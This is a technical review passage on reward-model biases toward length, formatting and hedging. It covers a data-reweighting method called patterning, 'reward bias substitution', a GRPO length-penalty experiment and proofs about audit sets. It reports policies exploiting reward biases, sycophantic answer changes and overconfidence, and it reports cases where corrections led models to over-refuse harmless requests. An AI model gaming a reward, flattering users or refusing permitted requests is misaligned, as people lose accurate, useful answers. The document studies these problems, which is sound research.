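Reward models are known to favour formatting such as lists, headers, bold text and emoji. Chat models usually write the first three in Markdown, a notation in which a hash sign marks a header and double asterisks mark bold. A program can delete most of this markup without changing any words, so matched pairs for formatting are easier to make than matched pairs for length. Lists need more care, because joining their items into a paragraph may require connecting words. Deleting an emoji can also change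 the tone.

Each pair should be tested on prompts that call for structure, such as a request for installation steps, and prompts that don't, such as a request for a condolence message. Suppose formatting should raise the reward by 0.3 for the installation steps and lower it by 0.3 for the message, but the reward model adds 0.6 in both cases. Subtracting 0.6 from the reward of every formatted answer brings the average effect to zero, which is correct. But the reward is still wrong on both prompts, because it neither favours numbered steps in the instructions nor discourages bullet points in the message.

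Researchers have studied formatting bias as a separate topic since at least *From lists to emojis* (2025), by Zhang, Xiong and colleagues. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, cite that paper as evidence that policies readily exploit such biases. Their experiments use RM-Bench, the benchmark used for the Easy and Hard comparisons in earlier sections.

RM-Bench contains 1,327 prompts on chat, code, maths and safety. It gives each right and wrong answer in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown. Pairing every style of the right answer with every style of the wrong one produces nine comparisons per pair. The right answer is more elaborate in three of them (Easy), the wrong answer is more elaborate in three (Hard), and the styles match in three (Normal).

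Only one of the three Hard comparisons isolates markup, by pairing a detailed plain-text answer with a detailed Markdown one. The other two pair a short right answer with a longer wrong one, so a low Hard score doesn't show whether length or formatting caused it. Comparing two styles of the same answer would be a more direct test. The benchmark contains the texts for this, but the official scores don't include it.

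The best reward model in Wang and colleagues' comparison scores 97.6% on Easy and 93.5% on Hard, after its developers curated tens of millions of preference pairs. But a model can score well on style and still do badly on other features. Skywork-Llama-8B scores 97.0% on Easy and 86.5% on Hard, yet its accuracy fell by 27 points when the right answer contained a hedge.

### Patterning

Curating that much data is expensive. Patterning, the method that Wang and colleagues test, keeps the existing preference pairs and changes how much each one counts. It works as follows:

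1. Train a reward model in the usual way. Here it was a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, trained on 74,508 pairs.
2. Sample 400 slightly different sets of network weights near the trained ones, favouring those that still fit the training data.
3. For each sample, compute the loss on the Easy, Normal and Hard comparisons and on every training pair. The susceptibility of split i to pair j is −Cov(loss on split i, loss on pair j − average training loss). It estimates how the loss on the split would change if the pair counted for more.
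4. Choose a target change for each split. The main target was (2, −1, −2), which asks for a higher loss on Easy and lower losses on Normal and Hard.
5. Solve for the smallest set of changes to the pairs' weights that would produce the target if the effects were linear, and multiply these changes by a chosen strength.
6. Retrain the reward model on the reweighted pairs. If a pair's weight is negative, swap its chosen and rejected responses.

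The developer never has to name a feature, because the target refers only to benchmark losses. A second version of the method sets fifteen targets, one for each split in each of five categories of prompt. The results are averages over five training runs:

| Accuracy | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 66.9% | 77.4% |
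| Patterning, three targets | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 66.4% | 76.0% |
| Patterning, fifteen targets | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 68.6% | 73.1% |

The 14.2-point gain on Hard roughly matches the best published result for a comparable method, SteerRM, which suppresses Markdown-related features inside the network. Some loss on Easy is expected when style stops helping, but here that loss was part of the target itself. Wang and colleagues used RM-Bench both to define the target and to measure the result, and they consulted RewardBench2 when choosing their settings, so neither benchmark is a fully independent test. Computing the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on high-end processors, but the weights can be reused. Applied without change to Gemma models with 2 and 27 billion parameters, they raised Hard accuracy by 16.0 and 13.6 points, though the gain on a Llama model was only 2.8 points.

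Breaking the results down by category changes the picture. The gap between Easy and Hard accuracy is a rough measure of how much a reward model favours elaborate answers:

| Easy accuracy minus Hard accuracy, in points | Original weights | Three targets | Fifteen targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 60.6 | −0.4 | 46.5 |
| Code | 43.9 | 43.8 | 39.7 |
| Maths | 67.3 | 42.1 | 27.4 |
| Harmful requests | 2.2 | −7.0 | 0.6 |
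| Harmless requests that sound alarming | 21.4 | −36.9 | 9.9 |
| Average | 39.1 | 8.3 | 24.8 |
| Average, ignoring sign | 39.1 | 26.0 | 24.8 |

The three-target version looks far better than the fifteen-target one on the signed average, but the two are about equal when sign is ignored. The three-target version removed the bias on chat, didn't change it on code, and reversed it on harmless requests that sound alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. Easy accuracy on those requests fell by 44 points.

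Wang and colleagues traced much of this drop to 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected response is a short refusal and the chosen one is at least twice as long. Patterning had cut the average weight of these pairs to 0.27, compared with 0.97 for all pairs, and had reversed more than a quarter of them. Restoring their weights to 1 reduced the drop from 44 points to 13 and left the gain on Hard intact. In these pairs, the longer response is better because it answers a harmless question, so treating its length as a bias taught the reward model to prefer refusals.

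### Formatting or length

Since RM-Bench varies both length and markup, one might expect patterning to act on both. To check, Wang and colleagues took the difference in each surface feature between the chosen and rejected responses and correlated it with the pair's new weight. A negative correlation means that pairs count for less when the winner has more of the feature. The strongest was for word count, at −0.228. The formatting features also had negative correlations, but these nearly vanished among pairs whose responses differed by fewer than 30 words:

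| Correlation with the pair's weight | All 74,508 pairs | 17,029 pairs of similar length |
|---|---|---|
| Numbered items | −0.075 | −0.006 |
| List items of any kind | −0.073 | +0.005 |
| Headers | −0.063 | −0.018 |
| Words in capitals | −0.055 | +0.016 |

With 17,029 pairs, chance produces correlations of about 0.008, so the two correlations for lists are indistinguishable from zero. Patterning had seemed to discount formatting because longer responses contain more of it. Similarly, the coefficient on lists in Arena's style control fell by almost three-quarters once the fit included length. Responses of similar length probably differ less in formatting too. That would shrink the correlations somewhat but wouldn't explain why two of them changed sign.

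The weights were not simply a function of length either. When Wang and colleagues reweighted the pairs by word count alone, in a single run, Hard accuracy rose from 42% to 72%, Easy accuracy fell from 88% to 46%, and RewardBench2 accuracy fell by 9 points. They didn't tune this version, so a milder one might have done better. Still, the run shows that a correction that doesn't use markup can raise Hard accuracy by 30 points on a benchmark of length and formatting bias.

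Correcting a reward for the wrong feature can create a new bias. Suppose a reward rises by one point per 100 words and doesn't depend on markup. If answers with lists average 300 words and answers without them average 200, answers with lists score one point higher on average. A developer can make the averages equal by subtracting one point from every answer with a list. But the reward still rises with length, and adding list markup to an otherwise unchanged answer now lowers its reward by one point.

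A test can separate the effects of formatting and length by using short and long versions of each answer, both with and without markup, and keeping the substance the same in all four. Comparing versions with and without markup at each length gives the effect of formatting. Comparing short and long versions, either both with markup or both without, gives the effect of length.

Tests for hedging also need to control for length. Fein and colleagues' hedged opening is seven words longer than their direct one, and the four reward models that penalize hedges most heavily also penalize verbosity on GSM8K. DeBERTa, which favours long answers, had by far the smallest penalty for hedging. Leng and colleagues' confidence scores show a bias against doubt even at equal length, but length may still account for some of the 22.6 points. Adding a third opening that is as long as the hedged one but expresses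 no doubt would show how many.

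## When removing one bias strengthens another

Correcting a reward for length can change how much a policy hedges, flatters or formats, even if the correction doesn't involve those features. Features of responses are correlated, so a correction that stops a policy from exploiting one feature can lead it to exploit another. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution and cite a precedent in image classification, where training a model to ignore one misleading cue made it rely more on a second.

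### How a length penalty affects other features

An earlier formula gave the change in mean length on a prompt as approximately Cov_x(r, length)/β. The same formula holds for any other feature φ. Subtracting α per token from the reward therefore shifts the mean of φ by about

−α · Cov_x(length, φ)/β,

where the covariance is over the reference policy's answers to that prompt. Suppose length has a standard deviation of 50 tokens, the number of hedges has a standard deviation of 2, and their correlation is 0.5. The covariance is then 50, and with β = 1 a penalty of 0.01 per token removes half a hedge from the average answer. The reward treats hedges exactly as it did before, but shorter answers contain fewer of them.

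Whether this does any harm depends on which hedges disappear. Lamparth and colleagues therefore classify a correction by comparing two policies, one trained on the original reward and one on the corrected reward, with the same β. They look at true quality and at the average of every spurious feature other than the one the correction targets:

| Outcome | True quality | Averages of the other spurious features |
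|---|---|---|
| Success | Rises | Unchanged |
| Success with a side shift | Rises | At least one changes |
| Substitution | Falls or stays the same | At least one changes |
| Overcorrection | Falls | Unchanged |
| No effect | Unchanged | Unchanged |

A side shift can go in either direction, so a length correction that also made a policy less sycophantic would count as a success with a side shift.

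Overcorrection may happen because the correction is too strong or because it removes useful information. To tell these causes apart, Lamparth and colleagues suggest applying various fractions of the correction. If some fraction gives better answers than no correction, the full correction was too strong. If no fraction does, the correction is removing useful information.

Whether a correction helps or harms can also depend on the audit set used to fit it. In one simulation with a curved reward, fitting the correction on one audit set lowered true quality by 0.10, while fitting it on another raised true quality by 0.14.

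### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

Lamparth and colleagues looked for substitution in real training runs, using group relative policy optimization (GRPO). This algorithm samples several answers to each prompt, here four, and makes the ones that score above the group's average more likely. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with Skywork-Llama-8B as the reward model and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points of reward per 100 tokens. At each setting, they trained four policies for 600 steps with different random seeds.

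They then tested the policies on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions without answer options. On TriviaQA, the policies also stated the probability that each answer was right. To measure sycophancy, the researchers counted how often a policy changed its answer after a user questioned it.

| | Before training | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
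|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length, in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Mean stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Expected calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Chance that a right answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Right answers abandoned when questioned | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

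The heavier penalty made answers shorter, as intended, and left MMLU accuracy intact. But it made the policy less accurate on TriviaQA and more confident. Training without a penalty had neither effect, so the penalty caused both. Sycophancy did not change significantly.

Lamparth and colleagues classify this as harmful substitution, meaning that the policy started to exploit confidence once length was penalized. This explanation is plausible because many reward models penalize hedging, as Fein and colleagues found, and a length penalty further encourages the policy to omit hedges. However, most of the increase in calibration error came from lost accuracy. The gap between mean confidence and accuracy grew from 24 points to 43, and 15 of those 19 points came from the fall in accuracy. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the penalty damaged the answers than that the policy had started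 to exploit confidence. To show that it had, the researchers would need to measure how the reward changes with stated confidence among answers of equal length, which they propose but did not do.

The 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy under the heavier penalty runs from 29% to 52%, so the drop could be small or very large. The lighter penalty brought mean length close to its starting value, and its effects on accuracy and confidence could be due to chance. Clear harm appeared only when the penalty pushed length well below that value. All runs used one policy, one reward model and one set of prompts.

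Other length penalties have had different side effects. Lamparth and colleagues cite work by Miao and colleagues (2025) in which policies trained with a similar penalty became overcautious and refused too much, although the evidence is examples rather than measurements. A LessWrong post by Luc Feron and a co-author, *side effects of length penalty in rl*, describes GRPO runs on maths problems that penalised the length of the model's reasoning. The reasoning became more faithful on a test that plants hints in MMLU questions, although they had expected that shorter reasoning might leave out important information. They also found some laziness and shortcuts, but nothing they considered very concerning. The models and task were different, so these results don't contradict the TriviaQA finding, but they show that a side effect can be an improvement.

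### Length and endorsement in personal advice

The direction of a side effect depends on how the features are correlated, which can be hard to guess. Lamparth and colleagues tested whether sycophantic answers are long and flattering, as one might expect, using 14,375 responses from eight models to posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They used only posts where other Reddit users had judged the poster to be at fault. A language model judged whether each response endorsed what the poster had done.

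Endorsing responses were 124.5 characters shorter on average, after controlling for the model and the post (95% interval 108.9 to 140.0). This may be because criticism takes more explaining than approval. If the same relationship holds among one policy's answers to a single post, penalizing length would make endorsement more common.

These data can't establish that, because they contain only one response per model for each post. The comparison is therefore between responses from different models, after removing each model's average difference in length. The formula for side shifts requires the covariance among many answers from one policy to the same post, which researchers could measure by sampling more answers.

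The result also depends on how sycophancy is measured. The models had separately given a one-word verdict on each author, and responses whose verdict favoured the author were only 15 characters shorter, a difference that could be due to chance. The verdict and the judge's label agreed on 72% of responses. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment on detecting reward exploitation that found the opposite relationship, in which a policy trained to exploit either sycophancy or verbosity also did more of the other. A length penalty might therefore increase sycophancy in one setting and reduce it in another.

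### Why scores on a fixed set of responses can't identify the outcome

A developer cannot always predict these effects by testing the corrected reward model more thoroughly. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on an audit set can distinguish success, success with a side shift, substitution and overcorrection in every case, even if the score uses the true quality of each response.

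The proof needs only one reward model and one correction. Responses have three features, which can be thought of as length, confidence and quality, each measured in standard deviations. The learned reward is

length + confidence + quality,

and the correction subtracts length, leaving confidence + quality. On the audit set, the three features are uncorrelated Gaussians, so the correction removes exactly the right amount.

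The developer then trains from one of four reference policies. Under each, all three features have a mean of zero, and confidence is uncorrelated with quality. The policies differ only in how length is correlated with the other two features. In this Gaussian setting, the optimal policy's mean for a feature is exactly that feature's covariance with the reward, divided by β. With β = 1, the means before the correction are

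confidence: 1 + correlation of length with confidence

quality: 1 + correlation of length with quality.

After the correction, both means are 1.

| Reference policy | Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Mean confidence, before → after | Mean quality, before → after | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | −0.5 | 1 → 1 | 0.5 → 1 | Success |
| Second | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 → 1 | 0.5 → 1 | Success with a side shift |
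| Third | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.5 → 1 | 1.1 → 1 | Substitution |
| Fourth | 0 | 0.5 | 1 → 1 | 1.5 → 1 | Overcorrection |

The audit set, the reward, the correction and the true quality of every response are the same in all four rows. Any score computed from them must also be the same, including ranking accuracy, the correlation between reward and length, and the change in reward on matched pairs. Adding more audit responses or features wouldn't distinguish the rows, because they differ only in how the reference policy writes.

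The table also shows that substitution is a broad category. With the second and third reference policies, the correction weakens a second bias by making the policy less confident. The second bias gets stronger only if the correlation between length and confidence is negative. With a correlation of −0.5, mean confidence rises from 0.5 to 1, and the proof still holds.

Another limitation is that the comparison keeps β fixed. Without the length term, the corrected reward varies less, so the policy generally moves less far from the reference. For the fourth reference policy, the KL divergence falls from 2 to 1. If the developer lowers β until the divergence is 2 again, mean quality after the correction is 1.41 instead of 1, which recovers most of the loss. But mean confidence also rises from 1 to 1.41. The divergence that previously came from changing length now comes from raising both confidence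 and quality further, so the outcome is substitution instead of overcorrection. For the third reference policy, the same adjustment turns a small loss of quality into a gain, from 1.1 to 1.45. The main conclusion still holds, because the outcomes differ between reference policies while the audit scores don't. But a developer who finds that a correction lowered quality should check whether the correction simply weakened optimization.

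Scores that use only rankings also don't measure the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward leaves all rankings unchanged but has the same effect on the optimal policy as halving β.

Audit scores can still help a developer choose which reward models to try, but they can't prove that a correction worked. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues (2025) with ten reward models of varying quality, in which benchmark accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with best-of-N performance and 0.61 with PPO performance.

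### What is enough to identify the outcome

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that a developer can identify the outcome by measuring true quality and the averages of the other spurious features in both policies' responses. This is true almost by definition, since changes in those quantities define the outcomes. The proof doesn't depend on how the developer produced the second policy, so the test works for changes to DPO's loss or training data as well as for corrected reward models.

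Applying it takes more work because the developer has to run some optimization with both rewards, measure quality by something other than the reward, and decide which features to track. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy. Even then, an untracked feature may have shifted, so the developer can conclude at most that no tracked feature did. Correcting several features at once has the same limit.

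The impossibility proof relies on audit responses that don't come from the reference policy. If the developer samples the audit set from that policy and knows β, the same responses can be reweighted to estimate what the optimal policy would do, without any training. For each prompt, the estimated mean of a feature is

Σ φ(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Σ exp(r(y)/β),

where the sums are over the sampled responses. Computing this with the original and the corrected reward, for every tracked feature and for true quality, gives the changes that determine the outcome.

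This shortcut works only when optimization is weak. If the reward is Gaussian with a standard deviation equal to β, 1,000 weighted samples carry about as much information as 370 ordinary ones. If the standard deviation is three times β, a single response is likely to dominate the estimate. In the GRPO experiment, β was 0.02, so under the heavier penalty a difference of 50 tokens changed the reward by 200 times β. No realistic number of samples would have been enough. The estimate would also have described an optimum that the model was still far from after 600 training steps.

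With less work, the same samples can also help predict which other features a length correction is likely to shift. The within-prompt check described earlier already scores 64 answers to each prompt. Counting hedges and measuring sycophancy in those answers would show which features are correlated with length and are therefore likely to shift.

### Thirty published corrections

None of the 30 published works in Lamparth and colleagues' survey had enough of this evidence to establish success.

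| Evidence | Works |
|---|---|
| True quality fell in at least one setting | 5 |
| Quality of the policy's answers rose, but reporting on other features was missing or incomplete | 12 |
| No measurement that isolates the correction's effect on the policy's quality | 13 |

For two of the five works in the first row, the evidence comes from Lamparth and colleagues' re-test of post-hoc calibration and the linear probe, not from the original papers. The probe made answers worse for only one reward model, so a method in this row can still be useful. A few of the twelve works in the second row tracked length or refusals, but no work in the survey measured the resulting policy's confidence.

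Some of the classifications are debatable. Lamparth and colleagues count Park and colleagues' length penalty for DPO as a failure in one setting, because the win rate on Reddit summaries fell from about 56% to 45% at the same β. They estimate the drop is significant, while Park and colleagues described it as not significant. Each result comes from a single training run. When Park and colleagues compared policies of equal average length, which meant using different values of β, the penalty improved the win rate. A developer who is free to tune β will care more about the comparison at equal length.

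The survey therefore doesn't show that most corrections fail. Twelve works report better answers, and some of those corrections may have had no side effects. But readers can't tell which ones, because the papers don't report what happened to the other features.

### Averages that stay the same while dependence varies

This classification relies on averages over all prompts, so, like a check on mean length, it can miss changes that cancel out across prompts. Suppose the correlation between length and hedging is 0.5 in the reference policy's answers to factual questions and −0.5 in its answers to open-ended ones. With β = 1 and a standard deviation of 50 tokens, a penalty of 0.01 per token lowers hedging by a quarter of a standard deviation on factual questions and raises it by the same amount on open-ended ones. If both kinds of question are equally common, average hedging doesn't change,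 so a developer would see no side shift even though the policy now sounds more confident on factual questions.

The classification also doesn't show whether the correction removed the dependence it targeted. In the 200-token example, other properties of the answers vary independently of length, so the uniform penalty changes neither quality nor any other feature, and its outcome is "no effect". A perfect correction, which made the reward independent of length on every prompt, would get the same label because it would also leave quality and the other features unchanged. Yet under the uniform penalty, padding still changes the reward on every prompt, and stronger optimization would exploit that.

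Testing only for dependence on length misses corrections that remove this dependence but make answers worse. In the impossibility proof, the corrected reward is confidence + quality, which doesn't change when only length changes. It would pass any matched-pair test for length, but the answers get worse with the third and fourth reference policies.

| | Effect of length alone on the corrected reward | Averages after optimization |
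|---|---|---|
| Uniform penalty, 200-token example | Reward changes on every prompt | No side shift and no loss of quality |
| Impossibility proof, third reference policy | None | Confidence shifts and quality falls |
| Impossibility proof, fourth reference policy | None | Quality falls |

Researchers need within-prompt tests to find out whether the reward still depends on length, and tests of the optimized policy to find out what else changed. The calibration re-test, which included only the first kind, found that the calibrated rewards still depended on length within prompts, but it didn't measure confidence or sycophancy in the selected answers. For the two reward models whose answers got worse on AlpacaEval, Lamparth and colleagues therefore can't tell whether the cause was overcorrection or substitution.

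A developer can get both kinds of evidence from the same best-of-N run by recording length, hedging, sycophancy and quality for each prompt. As with slopes, the developer should report the changes for each kind of prompt and the average of their squares.

Even a breakdown by prompt isn't enough to assess confidence, because models C and D hedged equally often but only Model D's hedges were informative. Comparing stated confidence in right and wrong answers, as the GRPO experiment did, reveals this difference. In that experiment, the heavier penalty made stated confidence a worse guide to which answers were right.
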